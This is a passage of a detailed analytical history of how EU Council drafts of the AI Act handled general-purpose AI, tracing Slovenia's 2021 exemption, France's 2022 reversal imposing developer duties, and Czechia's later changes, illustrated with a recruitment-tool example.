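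The Portuguese and Slovak governments were worried about AI assistants more than a year before ChatGPT was released. Portugal warned that people might rely on a digital assistant for financial, legal or medical advice, and that none of the law's eight sensitive areas seemed to cover this. It added that such an assistant could harm society as a whole, for example by promoting certain products or ideologies over others. Slovakia listed voice assistants among the products that might already pose a high risk.

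Portugal proposed letting the Commission add high-risk uses outside the eight areas. Spain wanted this too, and Belgium had reservations about a list of areas that nobody could extend. The change would have let the Commission respond to an assistant that gives medical advice. But the Commission would still have had to regulate one use at a time, and the duties would have depended on what the provider said the assistant was for.

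### What the Council left out

The Council published the table in January 2022 with some passages removed. The replies appear in the same order under each provision, so readers can often guess whose comments are missing. Bulgaria's replies come between Poland's and Slovakia's, and Italy's come between Czechia's and Malta's. For the first 17 articles, the public version shows no Bulgarian comments and only one Italian comment, a short request for clarification about banks. Some of France's comments are also missing.

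Several of the gaps are in important places. One passage is missing between Slovakia's and Estonia's comments on the definition of intended purpose, where both made their main points. It is probably Italy's, because the Council published comments from the other governments that could appear there. Another passage is missing at the same point under the definition of foreseeable misuse. A longer one, running over two pages, is missing after Poland's comment on the definition of a provider.

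Italy or Bulgaria may therefore have raised general-purpose AI too, and either could have proposed wording that Slovenia later used. The content of the 18th reply is also unknown, because the table includes only 17.

### From the comments to Slovenia's draft

By 22 November, less than four weeks after the deadline, Slovenia had added a title on general-purpose AI to its draft. The progress report explains that when a company builds general-purpose technology into its own system, the technology's original provider may have little or no influence over whether that system complies with the law. Slovenia therefore assigned the role of provider to whoever gives the technology a purpose and markets it.

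Spain's comments are the most likely written source for Slovenia's solution. Both countries used the same term, and the solution follows easily from Spain's idea that a general-purpose system gets its purpose when someone deploys it. Slovenia's reasoning about influence is closer to Portugal's complaint that providers cannot control what users do. Estonia's proposal would instead have made developers responsible for high-risk uses they could foresee.

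Slovenia certainly worked closely from the comments. Portugal had written that "AI system providers will carry most obligations and requirements", and the progress report attributes the same words to "several" governments. Belgium had called the high-risk requirements "sometimes slightly vague", a phrase the report attributes to "many delegations". It is therefore plausible that Slovenia also took the idea for its new title from a government. The report is also a poor guide to how many governments held a view, since Slovenia could present one government's sentence as the opinion of several.

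The report lists how to divide duties as one of the main unresolved issues. It suggests that governments might need to reconsider who is responsible for what, because AI value chains are complex and the boundaries between companies are often unclear. Slovenia had drafted an answer for general-purpose AI while the larger question of responsibility was still open.

### Who spoke first

FLI's paper came before the governments' comments, which came before Slovenia's draft. This is only the order in which they put their views in writing. Officials had met in the working party and at two workshops before FLI published anything, and the progress report does not record what individual governments said there.

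Portugal began its comments on open-source repositories with "It came to our attention", which suggests that somebody outside the government had raised the matter. Portugal did not say who. Estonia's comment reads more like an official's own observation. Estonia borrowed its solution from product safety law and called GPT-3 a Microsoft system, a description an AI specialist probably would not have used. This evidence is weak, since an official could have got the idea from a specialist and the details wrong.

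In its comment, Slovakia put "general purpose" in quotation marks, asked for a clear statement "if" the law was meant to exclude such software, and gave the reason that might justify excluding it. This reads like a reply to something its officials had heard. The Commission is an obvious possible source, because it had presented the proposal to the governments and answered their questions. In an undated remark, the Commission said it saw no need to define general-purpose AI. If its officials were already making that argument in the autumn of 2021, that would explain Slovakia's question.

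## The Slovenian text of November 2021

Slovenia's draft was the first version of the AI Act to mention general-purpose AI systems, and it did so to exempt them. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021), which went to governments on 29 November, adds a title containing only Article 52a, and a recital, 70a, that explains the article. Slovenia also added a clause about these systems to the definition of intended purpose. In the cover note, it presented these changes as a clarification.

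Slovenia had not yet redrafted Articles 8 to 22, which contain the requirements for high-risk systems and most of the provider's duties, when it exempted one group of companies from those duties. The text still required, for example, that training data be "free of errors and complete", although nine governments had complained about that rule.

### What Article 52a provided

Under the first paragraph, selling a general-purpose AI system, putting it into service or using it does not by itself bring the system under the law. This is because, under the clause in Article 3, these systems "shall not be considered as having an intended purpose", and so cannot have a high-risk one. Under Slovenia's text, a company that advertises a model for any task involving text does not thereby intend people to use it for recruitment, a point the Commission had left unclear.

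This also limited what the Commission could do later. Slovenia wanted it to consider every two years whether to update the list of high-risk uses. But adding a new use, such as setting salaries, would affect only systems intended for that use. Legislators would have to amend the law to cover developers of general-purpose models.

Under the second paragraph, anyone who markets or uses a general-purpose system for a purpose that the law regulates counts as the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The third paragraph applies the same rule to anyone who builds a general-purpose system into another AI system with a regulated purpose, even if they don't modify it. Regulated purposes include some that are not high-risk. For example, a shop that turned GPT-3 into a customer chatbot would have to make sure customers knew they were talking to a machine. The developer of a general-purpose system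 could also become a provider if it used the system to build and sell its own recruitment tool.

The fourth paragraph applies these rules to open-source software too. A volunteer who publishes a model online gets the same exemption as OpenAI, and a firm that builds a high-risk product on that model has the same duties as one that builds on GPT-3. The firm using the volunteer's model may have nobody to ask for information, but it can often inspect and retrain the model, which OpenAI's customers could not do with GPT-3 itself.

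Recital 70a ends by stating that providers of general-purpose systems "should cooperate, as appropriate" with the companies and organisations that use them. The Commission had asked the same of suppliers of pre-trained models in recital 60. Slovenia added general-purpose AI but wrote no article requiring this cooperation.

### The recruitment tool under Slovenia's text

The ten-person firm that builds a tool for ranking job applicants would be in much the same position as before. The supermarket's position would change if it pasted CVs directly into the language model instead of using the firm's tool.

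| Company | Under the Commission's proposal | Under Slovenia's text |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the language model | No high-risk duties, on the usual reading | No duties |
| Recruitment firm | Provider | Provider |
| Supermarket that buys the firm's tool | User | User |
| Supermarket that uses the model directly | Unclear | Provider |

Recruitment was on the list of high-risk uses, so the third paragraph would have made the firm the provider. The firm would have had to describe in its technical documentation any pre-trained system it used and, where relevant, the origin of the training data. The developer would have had this information but no obligation to share it. National authorities could also have demanded to see the training data and, if necessary, the source code, and the firm might have had neither. If the tool discriminated against women, an authority could have ordered the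 firm to correct it or take it off the market, but Article 52a would have made it hard to order the developer to retrain the model.

The second paragraph does make the supermarket responsible, as the provider, when it uses the model directly, so it can no longer argue that it merely used someone else's product. This helps the applicants, because somebody would always have to answer for the system that ranks them. But the supermarket would also have to document a model it knows almost nothing about, even if it had only opened an account and written some instructions.

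Slovenia added a similar rule to Article 28 for systems that start with a harmless purpose, such as a spam filter that somebody converts into a CV filter. That rule applies when somebody changes a system's intended purpose. General-purpose systems have no intended purpose to change, so they needed a separate article.

Read literally, the second paragraph also covers private individuals. The law's definition of a "user" leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities, but Article 52a applies to "any person". A family that asked a language model to compare nannies' CVs would be the provider of a high-risk system and would have to carry out a conformity assessment. This looks like a result of hurried drafting, and a court would probably have found a way around it.

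### How broad the exemption was

Recital 70a of the Slovenian text describes general-purpose AI systems as systems "able to perform generally applicable functions", such as recognising images or speech, generating audio or video, detecting patterns, answering questions and translating. Article 3 does not define them. GPT-3 clearly fits the recital's description. Slovenia also added the term "generative AI systems" to the definition of AI, a year before ChatGPT came out, and a recital lists text, video and images as examples of their output. The drafters were therefore probably thinking of systems that write text as well as older tools that transcribe speech or read scanned documents.

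The description covers far more than GPT-3, since most machine learning detects patterns of some kind. It also depends on what a system can do, not on what its provider sells it for. Suppose a company sells face recognition software to the police. Identifying people by their faces without their agreement is a high-risk use, so the company would normally be the provider of a high-risk system. It could now argue that it only sells image recognition, and that the police chose to use it on faces. If its brochures advertised the software for police work, it would probably lose, because it would have marketed the system for a regulated purpose. It would have a better chance if its brochures were less specific, so the article gave companies a reason to keep their marketing vague.

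Slovenia also did not explain whether the exemption would override the law's bans. The Commission had proposed to ban AI that uses subliminal techniques "in order to" distort people's behaviour harmfully. Slovenia extended this to systems that have that effect, whatever their aim. The ban could therefore apply to a system with no stated purpose, but under Article 52a selling a general-purpose system did not make it subject to any provision of the law.

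### How early readers understood it

Early commentators read the article as an exclusion. *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), a note by the digital policy think tank Open Future, states that general-purpose AI (GPAI) systems would fall outside the law "unless they are used in combination with high-risk applications". Under this exception, when the recruitment firm builds its tool on the language model, the tool comes under the law, but the model's developer still has no duties.

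A week later, Malgieri and Tiani (2021) came to the same conclusion in *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act*, written for the Brussels Privacy Hub, a research centre at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. They noted that big technology companies develop many of these systems. They thought the changes could bring developers more clarity and fewer burdens, but warned of a slippery slope towards "protection gaps and fewer design duties". In the recruitment example, losing design duties is the more serious problem, because only the developer can retrain the model.

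The law firm Sidley Austin also told businesses that general-purpose systems would be outside the law. Its note, *EU Council Publishes Changes to Artificial Intelligence Act Proposal*, did not mention the second half of the article, under which a company that builds on such a system can become the provider. The recruitment firm would have had all of a provider's duties for a product based on GPT-3, but its owner could have read the note and concluded that the product was exempt. The law's maximum fine, which Sidley did mention, was still €30 million or 6 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

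### Small firms and large developers

Lilian Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle University, made the harshest criticism of the article. She said that Slovenia had "dumped all the effort and liability on small downstream deployers", who probably had neither the legal right nor the practical ability to examine the developer's model or fix it. Williams quotes her in *Inside Europe's fight for ethical AI*, published in the New Statesman in mid-2022, after France had proposed to reverse the policy.

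Edwards describes the recruitment firm's problem well, but not all companies that build on general-purpose AI are small. A large software company that wanted to make the same recruitment tool could refuse to buy a model unless the developer described the training data. Article 52a would have hurt firms without that bargaining power the most. The article covered only duties under the AI Act. Malgieri and Tiani noted that the Commission was consulting separately, until 10 January 2022, on who should pay compensation when an AI system harms somebody.

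Williams suggests that Slovenia listened to industry. Google had called for a new legal category, "deployers", to separate the businesses that use general-purpose AI from the companies that provide it. Google said it was willing to supply information to show that deployers were complying, but wanted no further obligations. Slovenia's text gave companies like Google most of what it wanted, and went further by not requiring them to supply the information. But the resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because a drafter could have reached the same result from Spain's comments.

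Williams also writes that a backlash led to France's reversal, without saying who protested or when. Besides Edwards, he quotes Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, who called the Slovenian version a "full exemption". Both spoke after the French proposal, so neither quotation shows that there was much of a backlash before it.

### Exclusion or first step

In July 2026, Uuk described the same text more favourably, without mentioning that it proposed an exemption for GPAI. He wrote that Slovenia had "floated the idea that GPAI might need its own treatment", and called this the earliest hint of a gap in a law built around how AI is used.

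The wording supports the reading of Open Future and the Brussels Privacy Hub. Article 52a gives developers no duties and keeps the law's original logic, in which duties depend on a system's purpose and fall on whoever chooses that purpose. The Commission reasoned similarly when it told governments that the law regulated only high-risk uses. Others had already hinted at a gap. Estonia had written to the Council about GPT-3 a month before, and Uuk himself says that FLI gave its warning in August. But Slovenia was the first to make these systems a separate category in a draft of the law.

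The new category could matter even though it began as an exemption. When the proposal did not mention general-purpose AI, a government that wanted duties for developers had to invent a term, explain it and find a place for it in the law. Now it could take Slovenia's article and propose changing it to impose duties instead. Governments also had to decide whether they could accept an explicit exemption, whereas they could have overlooked an omission.

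Some people who worried about much more advanced AI noticed this soon after the text came out. In an online discussion, one welcomed it as the first time an important government had considered regulating general AI. Others doubted it had anything to do with AI as capable as humans, since the description covered translation software. One participant thought no rules were better than unsuitable ones and would leave room for good rules later. Another argued that the exemption weakened the law, but that a separate category would let legislators regulate general-purpose systems without burdening every other low-risk product. Somebody else found the change fairly reasonable, but wanted developers to look for customers using their models for high-risk purposes, check whether those customers had registered their systems in the EU's database, and report any who had not.

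The sceptics were right about the description, which did not show how advanced a system was. But less than six months later, France used the new category to impose duties. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) reports that France proposed to delete Article 52a, but France kept some of the surrounding material. In the Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022), the French presidency said that it had updated recital 70a and moved it earlier in the law. It also turned Slovenia's list of functions into a formal definition, with the same examples in the same order.

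France clearly worked from Slovenia's text, but it might have acted even without that text, because governments were already asking who should do what in the value chain. The article probably made France's proposal easier to write, though it is less clear whether it gave France the idea of writing one.

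## The French reversal of May 2022

On 13 May 2022, France sent the other governments a new text on general-purpose AI that deleted Slovenia's exemption and gave the developers of these systems duties of their own. The seven-page draft, the Council of the European Union's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), adds three articles. Article 4a brings general-purpose AI systems under the law, Article 4b sets out their providers' duties, and Article 4c lets a provider avoid those duties by ruling out high-risk uses. A change to another article exempts small and medium-sized companies.

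### Which systems the text covered

France defined a general-purpose AI system as one "intended by the provider to perform generally applicable functions". People may use such a system in many contexts and build it into many other AI systems. Slovenia's earlier wording covered systems "able to" perform these functions. GPT-3 fits both definitions because OpenAI advertised it for almost any task involving text. If a company sells a model for writing weather reports and customers discover that it can also rank job applicants, the model is a general-purpose system under Slovenia's wording. It probably isn't one under France's, because the company intended it only for weather reports.

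The definition was still very broad. A company selling face recognition software to the police could describe it as general image recognition and so fall under Article 4b, which was lighter than the full rules for high-risk systems. It would gain much less by doing this than it would have under Slovenia's text.

Article 4a closed some possible loopholes. The duties applied even if a developer sold only a pre-trained model for customers to adapt, so OpenAI could not have argued that GPT-3 was exempt as an unfinished product. They applied to open-source systems too. France also stated that the law's bans and transparency rules covered general-purpose AI, which Slovenia had left unclear.

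Article 4b applied to any general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as part of one. Estonia had suggested judging systems by their foreseeable uses. Read literally, France's test was wider, because a use only had to be possible. A model that can read a CV can help rank job applicants, which is a high-risk use, so the text would have covered almost any large language model.

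### What Article 4b required

France did not apply all the high-risk rules to these systems. It picked out the ones below.

| Rule | What it covers | Applied to general-purpose AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9 | Finding, testing for and reducing risks | Yes |
| Article 10 | The quality of training data, including checks for bias | Yes |
| Article 11 | Technical documentation | Yes |
| Article 12 | Automatic logs of how the system operates | No |
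| Article 13(1) | A design that lets users interpret the system's output | No |
| Article 13(2) and most of 13(3) | Instructions that explain the system's abilities and limits | Yes |
| Article 14 | Human oversight | No |
| Article 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Yes |
| Article 17 | A quality management system within the company | No |

By this time France had already relaxed some of these rules. On 13 January it had sent governments a new version of Articles 8 to 15 in a note from the Council of the EU. According to the French presidency's progress report, which the Council issued on 16 May, the data quality requirements had become less strict. Providers also had to deal only with risks that came from developing the system and that they could realistically do something about. This made it more plausible that a language model's developer could comply.

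Most of the requirements refer to a system's intended purpose, which France told providers of general-purpose AI to read as the system's possible high-risk uses. The developer in the recruitment example would have to consider how its model might rank job applicants, even if it had never mentioned recruitment, and how it might mark exams, assess asylum applications or decide who gets a loan. Estonia's proposal had the same difficulty, and France set no limit on how many uses a developer had to test. But France did say that compliance should take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", so a regulator could hardly insist on tests that nobody knew how to do.

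The developer would check its own compliance, without an outside inspector. It had to compare its technical documentation with the requirements, and confirm that it had designed the system and was monitoring it as the documentation described. The Commission's proposal already let providers do their own checks for most of the uses on its list, so this was a limited concession. Unlike those providers, however, developers of general-purpose AI did not have to check their quality management.

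After the check, the developer would sign a declaration of conformity, put the CE mark on the system and register it in an EU database. A developer based outside the EU would need a representative there. Every developer would have to keep the technical documentation for ten years, monitor the system after putting it on sale and correct it if it stopped complying. France left out Article 62, under which providers of high-risk systems report serious incidents to the authorities.

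### Information for the recruitment firm

Article 4b also required providers of general-purpose AI to cooperate with companies that use their systems in high-risk products and to give them "the necessary information" to comply. The Commission and Slovenia had put this idea only in recitals, which cannot create duties. Under the French text, the ten-person recruitment firm could ask the developer where its training data came from and whether anyone had examined it for bias, and the developer would be legally required to help.

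The duty to cooperate was limited, however, by a requirement to protect intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets "as appropriate". Lilian Edwards, the law professor who had criticised Slovenia's text, told Williams that this exception "could pretty much render this duty non-existent". That is the worst case, since a developer could plausibly refuse to list its data sources but would find it harder to argue that the results of its bias tests were a trade secret. The words "as appropriate" also gave a regulator some room to disagree with the developer. But France did not provide a way to settle such a dispute, and a company with ten employees is unlikely to take a technology giant to court.

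| Company | Under Slovenia's text | Under France's text |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the language model | No duties | The duties in Article 4b, unless an exception applies |
| Recruitment firm | Provider | Provider, and the developer must help it |
| Supermarket that buys the firm's tool | User | User |
| Supermarket that uses the model directly | Provider | Probably provider, but no longer stated |

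The last row shows a step backwards. Slovenia's Article 52a had made the supermarket the provider if it pasted CVs straight into the model. France deleted that rule without replacing it in its new articles. Article 4b mentions "other providers" who put general-purpose systems into service as high-risk systems, so the drafters probably still saw the supermarket as a provider, but the rule making it one would have to come from another part of the law. France had been rewriting those other parts too and, according to the Council of the EU report, wanted to clarify when other companies take on a provider's responsibilities.

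The French text did more to address faults in the model itself. If the model gave women lower scores for warehouse jobs, the developer would have its own duty to correct the fault, rather than leaving every recruitment firm to work around it. Williams thought Article 65 was perhaps the greatest safeguard, which lets regulators force a provider to retrain a high-risk system or take it off the market.

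Edwards's other concern was the missing rule on human oversight. She thought developers of general-purpose AI would find it extremely tough to meet, but that their customers could not do much to meet it alone either. In the recruitment example, the firm could provide some oversight by showing the scores to a manager who is free to ignore them, but helping the manager understand why an applicant got a low score would be much harder. France had also left out the requirement that systems be designed so that people can interpret their output.

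### Two ways out

Article 4c exempted a provider from these duties if its instructions explicitly and in good faith excluded high-risk uses. The exclusion did not count if the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". If the provider later noticed or was told about "statistically significant trends of market misuse", it had to take all necessary measures to prevent further misuse.

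The effect of the French text would have depended heavily on how regulators read these lines. The developer of a language model that can be used for any text task nearly always has reason to think that somebody will use it for something forbidden. A strict regulator could therefore have rejected almost every exclusion, while a lenient one could have accepted a sentence in the terms of service. In the lenient case, most developers would probably have added the sentence and carried on as before.

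Under a valid exclusion, the developer's terms would forbid the recruitment firm's product, so the firm would have to find another model to comply. If it built the tool anyway, it would still be the provider of a high-risk system. The developer would not have to help it, because the duty to share information was part of Article 4b, which would not apply to the developer. One firm breaking the rules would also not amount to a statistically significant trend.

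France also exempted micro, small and medium-sized enterprises from everything in Article 4b. The EU defines these as companies with fewer than 250 employees and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. The exemption would have spared European start-ups the costs of compliance. But the risk from a model depends more on how many people use it, and for what, than on how many people its developer employs. A start-up with 40 employees could sell a model to thousands of companies, none of which could demand information from it.

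Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, told Williams that the French text was a "welcome improvement" but insufficient. He objected that it applied only some of the requirements, relied on self-assessment and exempted smaller companies. Technology companies complained that it went too far.

### From January to May

The Telecom Working Party examined Slovenia's text in detail on 11 January 2022, at a meeting France chaired. The French presidency gives the date of this meeting in several documents but does not describe what anyone said there about general-purpose AI.

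Most governments also sent written comments at the end of January. The General Secretariat of the Council collected the replies of 21 governments in a table dated 11 February, which covers Articles 30 to 85, a range that includes Slovenia's Article 52a. France, Germany, Greece, Romania, Cyprus and Luxembourg are not among them. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote in May that "several" governments had commented on Article 52a with various suggestions. Neither FLI's paper nor the documents in which France explained its changes name the governments that wanted to keep, amend or delete the article.

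Four days after the table, France sent out its version of Articles 40 to 52. This document, the Council of the European Union's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), is dated 15 February and has the same title as the later May text. Its cover note states that Article 52a had moved to Article 4a and was still under review. The annex still has the article in its old place, with Slovenia's wording unchanged, so France had apparently decided to reconsider the article before it knew what would replace it.

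The note is the best clue to where the change came from. France had just received the governments' comments and, according to the Council of the EU's progress report, took them into account when it drafted this part of the law. Some governments had probably objected to Article 52a, either in writing or at the January meeting. But the note does not show that France already meant to give developers duties in February. France may have been reviewing the article only to tidy up the wording.

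France asked for further comments on 24 March, and the General Secretariat of the Council circulated Estonia's reply on 20 April. Estonia had raised GPT-3 the previous autumn, but in this reply it left the rows for Article 52a blank. It may have had nothing to add to its January comments, or seen no point in correcting an article that France was already rewriting. It was still interested in what language models could do. In the same reply, more than seven months before ChatGPT came out, it proposed that people who publish AI-generated content, including text, should have to disclose this, partly to reduce fake news and harassment by social media bots.

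The form Estonia filled in still contained Slovenia's wording, so France probably had not shown governments a new version by then. France must have settled on the new duties between mid-February and 13 May.

France's position had changed since the autumn of 2021, when it wanted a narrower definition of a provider and thought misuse was too hard to predict. It also sent additional comments that autumn, in a document that included replies from Hungary and Ireland. The General Secretariat of the Council removed some passages from the document before publishing it, so France may have held views on general-purpose AI that its public comments do not show. A presidency is also supposed to draft for all 27 governments, so the text of 13 May may not reflect what French ministries wanted.

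### FLI's paper and the French draft

In May 2022, FLI published a paper that also proposed Articles 4a, 4b and 4c. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute’s paper on GPAI* (2022) dates it 1 May, 12 days before the French text, although the paper itself gives only the month. The matching article numbers and close dates look like evidence that one text copied the other.

The number 4a came from France, which had used it in February. FLI knew this, since its paper describes the French presidency as "considering moving the article to 4a". Anyone adding two articles after 4a would naturally number them 4b and 4c, so the shared numbers are not evidence that one text drew on the other. The articles also deal with different subjects. FLI's Article 4b is about who checks the system, while France's lists the developer's duties. FLI's Article 4c is about which other companies count as providers, while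 France's allows developers to opt out.

| Question | FLI's paper | France's text |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a system general-purpose? | What it is able to do, including purposes nobody intended | What its provider intends it to do |
| Which developers have duties? | All of them | Larger ones whose systems may have high-risk uses, unless they exclude those uses |
| Which requirements apply? | Article 15 in full, and the others "to the fullest extent possible" | Articles 9, 10, 11 and 15, and most of 13 |
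| Must the developer assess foreseeable misuse? | Yes | No separate duty, but likely misuse can invalidate an exclusion |
| Who must get information? | Users and others in the supply chain | Other providers, with protection for trade secrets, and users through the instructions |
| What happens after launch? | Regular checks for new risks | Monitoring and correction |
| Must the developer register the system? | Yes | Yes |
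| Who checks compliance? | An independent body | The developer |
| Can there be several providers? | Yes, under an article written for this purpose | Yes, but the new articles do not explain when |

The FLI and French texts both put real duties on developers, including registration, a declaration of conformity and the CE mark. Their definitions use the same list of functions because both took it from Slovenia. The other common elements come from the Commission's proposal, which anyone extending the high-risk rules to a new group of companies would have used. Where FLI and France had to make their own choices, they usually differed, and France nearly always chose the lighter duty.

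The Future of Life Institute (FLI) almost certainly had not seen the French draft when it wrote the paper, because the paper says France was thinking about moving Article 52a, when France was in fact about to delete it. A second version of the paper, also dated May 2022, describes the situation in the same way with slightly different wording. FLI was still well informed. France's February note was marked "LIMITE", the Council's label for restricted documents, so FLI had probably seen it or talked to somebody who had. A contact who told FLI about the review could also have passed FLI's arguments to the people doing it.

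It is harder to tell whether France had seen FLI's paper. If Open Future's date is right, French officials had less than two weeks to read it before they sent out their text, after more than ten weeks of reviewing Article 52a. The paper could have affected some details or strengthened a decision that officials had nearly made, but it cannot have started the review. If they read it, they rejected its independent inspections and its duties for every developer. They could also have known FLI's general argument from its 2021 paper or from conversations, so whether they read the May paper doesn't settle whether FLI influenced them.

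### What FLI did around the same time

Shortly before the French text came out, FLI and Edwards held a workshop for parliamentary assistants, where Uuk explained what general-purpose systems were, why the law should cover them and how it could do so. According to Jones, FLI's co-founder Max Tegmark also joined a panel on regulating AI in Tallinn on 12 May, the day before the French text, with the Estonian government's chief information officer. The panel shows that FLI did not deal only with Parliament, but it is no sign of influence on France.

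In the 1 June newsletter announcing France's backing for FLI, Jones correctly reported that the text required developers to manage risks and to make their systems accurate, robust and secure. He did not mention the main points on which France had not backed FLI: a developer could opt out by excluding high-risk uses, smaller companies were exempt, and developers would check their own compliance.

FLI was still asking for more at the time. In an article on the news site Euractiv on 30 May, Uuk and the technologist Kris Shrishak argued that the law should treat developers as providers, and companies that use general-purpose AI for specific applications "as exactly that: users" (quoted in Open Future, *Future of Life Institute’s op-ed on GPAI*, 2022).

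This differed from FLI's own paper, which had said that both the original developer and the companies that adapt its system could be providers. On the simplest reading of the Euractiv article, the recruitment firm would become only a user, and the developer would be responsible for a product it had never seen. The paper's version is more sensible, because only the recruitment firm knows how it turns the model's scores into a ranking. France also kept the firm as a provider.

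### How people explained the change at the time

France gave its reasons in the Council cover note to the May text and in the progress report. It wanted a better balance between the duties of developers and those of the companies that build high-risk products on the developers' systems. The cover note refers to a fair division of responsibilities along the AI value chain, and the progress report adds the aims of increasing trust in AI and creating a "level playing field". Neither document attributes the idea to a campaigner, a company or another government.

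This reason is plausible, since many governments had complained about the division of duties in October 2021. It also fits France's exemption for developers with few employees, which a presidency concerned with burdens on companies would have been more likely to grant than one concerned mainly with dangerous AI. But official cover notes are written to win agreement, and Slovenia had also presented its exemption, the opposite of France's approach, as a way of putting responsibility in the right place.

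The Future of Life Institute partly used the same argument. It cited a warning from ALLAI, a responsible AI organisation, that companies using general-purpose systems might be unable to make those systems comply. Small European firms could then lose access to the most advanced systems. The institute added that the developers were almost all large American or Chinese companies, while many of their customers were European.

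FLI also argued that one flaw in a widely used system could spread to hundreds of products, a reason France did not give. Researchers had found anti-Muslim bias in one such system, and FLI warned that such bias could end up in news articles, teaching materials and chatbots. France's public explanation is closer to ALLAI's concern about small companies than to FLI's about spreading flaws. French officials could have taken the argument about small companies from ALLAI, from FLI's summary of it, or from the governments that had been making similar points since the autumn.

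France may also have had an industrial motive. The Council of the European Union document shows that France's February draft proposed that technical standards for AI should strengthen the EU's "digital sovereignty", meaning its independence from foreign technology. Duties that exempted smaller developers would fall mostly on American companies and spare European start-ups. This motive is only a guess, since France did not give it as a reason for Article 4b, but it would explain both the duties and the exemption.

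Another explanation is the backlash that, according to Williams, "prompted a major U-turn". Some criticism was public before May. On 31 March, Edwards published an expert opinion on the law for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. Open Future's *Ada Lovelace publishes expert opinion on regulating AI in Europe* (2022) quotes her as pleased that Article 52a made clear when a company using general-purpose AI would count as a provider, but she criticised the way it treated these systems overall. But France had put Article 52a under review six weeks earlier, so any backlash that started the review must have come before mid-February. It could simply have been governments telling France that they disliked the article.

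"U-turn" is also slightly misleading, because the change came partly from a different country drafting the text. Slovenia wrote the exemption and France deleted it, and there is no sign that Slovenia changed its mind or that France had ever supported Article 52a.

### The meeting of 17 May

The progress report went out on 16 May and did not list general-purpose AI among the main unresolved issues. But the governments did not discuss the new text until the following day, in the Telecom Working Party, according to Agence Europe, so the report does not show whether they agreed with it.

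The Commission may have been one of the sceptics. In an undated remark, it said it saw no need to define general-purpose AI. If it said this at the meeting, it was opposing the idea behind the French text four days after the text came out, and is unlikely to have proposed that idea.

France had little time left to persuade other governments. It circulated its final compromise text on 15 June, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Timeline of Developments*, and Czechia took over the drafting two weeks later.

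## The Czech drafts and the Council's agreed position

Czechia wanted ministers to adopt the general approach in December 2022. On 17 June, two weeks before its presidency began, it sent the Telecom Working Party the Council of the European Union's *Options paper for the policy orientation debate on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022). The paper listed questions to settle first, and general-purpose AI was not among them.

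### What the options paper left out

Czechia asked governments for direction on four issues: the definition of AI, the classification of systems as high-risk, enforcement, and the exclusion of national security. It offered several options for each and planned to discuss them on 5 July. It did not mention the articles on general-purpose AI that France had proposed five weeks earlier.

Governments may already have accepted the French articles, but Czechia's list is weak evidence of that. Czechia based the list partly on the French progress report, which came out the day before governments discussed those articles. It also drew on governments' comments in meetings and in writing, so it could have picked up later complaints, but many ministries had probably not settled their views in five weeks. Czechia also described its four issues as only "some of the main" ones.

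The list suggests that in June Czechia did not expect general-purpose AI to hold up a deal, but it is poor evidence that governments agreed on the issue. Three months later, Czechia rewrote the most important of the French articles.

Some of the four issues also affected general-purpose AI indirectly. Every definition of AI that Czechia offered included machine learning, so the law would have covered GPT-3 whichever one governments chose. The dispute about the Commission's powers mattered more. Some governments disliked letting the Commission change important parts of the law through delegated acts, which let it amend a law unless Parliament or the Council objects. Czechia suggested resolving several of these disputes by using implementing acts, which let the Commission fill in details after a committee of national officials votes on its draft.

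### The July draft

Czechia put the most popular options into its second compromise text, a Council of the EU document dated 15 July, which the working party discussed five days later. Under this text, the Commission would use implementing acts to specify two disputed points: which techniques counted as AI, and when a system's output played such a minor part in a decision that the system was not high-risk.

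The Czech draft left France's rules on general-purpose AI almost unchanged. It still listed the requirements that developers had to meet and applied them directly. Governments had until 2 September to comment on the whole draft, including the French changes. Italy's reply, the Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text for Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), contains requests ranging from the definition of AI to the access logs that private companies should have to keep for their AI systems. Italy left the rows for Articles 4a to 4c blank. It may have been content with those articles or cared more about other subjects.

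### The September draft

Czechia split its third compromise text in two. On 22 September the working party discussed Articles 1 to 29, without the three articles on general-purpose AI that come straight after Article 4. Czechia sent those out the next day, in a Council of the EU note, for a meeting on 29 September. It did not explain the delay, but it may have needed more time because these articles contained one of its biggest changes.

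The French text set a fixed list of requirements for developers whose systems might be used for a high-risk purpose. Under the Czech text, the Commission would first adopt an implementing act to "specify and adapt" the high-risk requirements for such systems. It would have to consider the systems' characteristics, technical feasibility, and developments in technology and the market. Developers would not have to meet the requirements until the implementing act applied. Open Future's *New Czech presidency compromise proposal* (2022) accurately reported the same day that general-purpose AI was still in the law but the requirements no longer applied directly.

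Czechia explained that it wanted to tailor the requirements to general-purpose AI. It had used the governments' written comments to draft the articles, so some governments had probably objected to the French list, though Czechia did not name them. The change also suited Czechia's timetable, because by December governments only had to agree that the Commission would later work out how the developer of a language model could show that its training data was good enough for uses the developer knew nothing about.

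Czechia also expanded the requirements the developer might face. France's list had left out the rules on automatic logs, human oversight, and designing a system so that users can interpret its output. Czechia brought these rules back by replacing the list with a reference to the whole chapter of requirements, Articles 8 to 15. Lilian Edwards had criticised France for leaving out human oversight, so the Czech draft was closer to what she wanted on this point.

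But the drafting was confused. Czechia kept a French sentence under which references to that chapter meant only the requirements "set out in the present Article". This made sense when the article listed requirements, but Czechia replaced the list with a reference back to the chapter, which made the definition circular. The Council's summary of the final text also said that only "certain requirements" would apply. A Commission official could have cited either passage to argue for leaving out human oversight.

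### Opting out

Czechia kept the French exceptions but made them harder to abuse. A developer could still avoid Article 4b by excluding high-risk uses in its instructions, but it now had to exclude "all" of them. France had written "any", which a lawyer might have read as allowing the developer to exclude just one.

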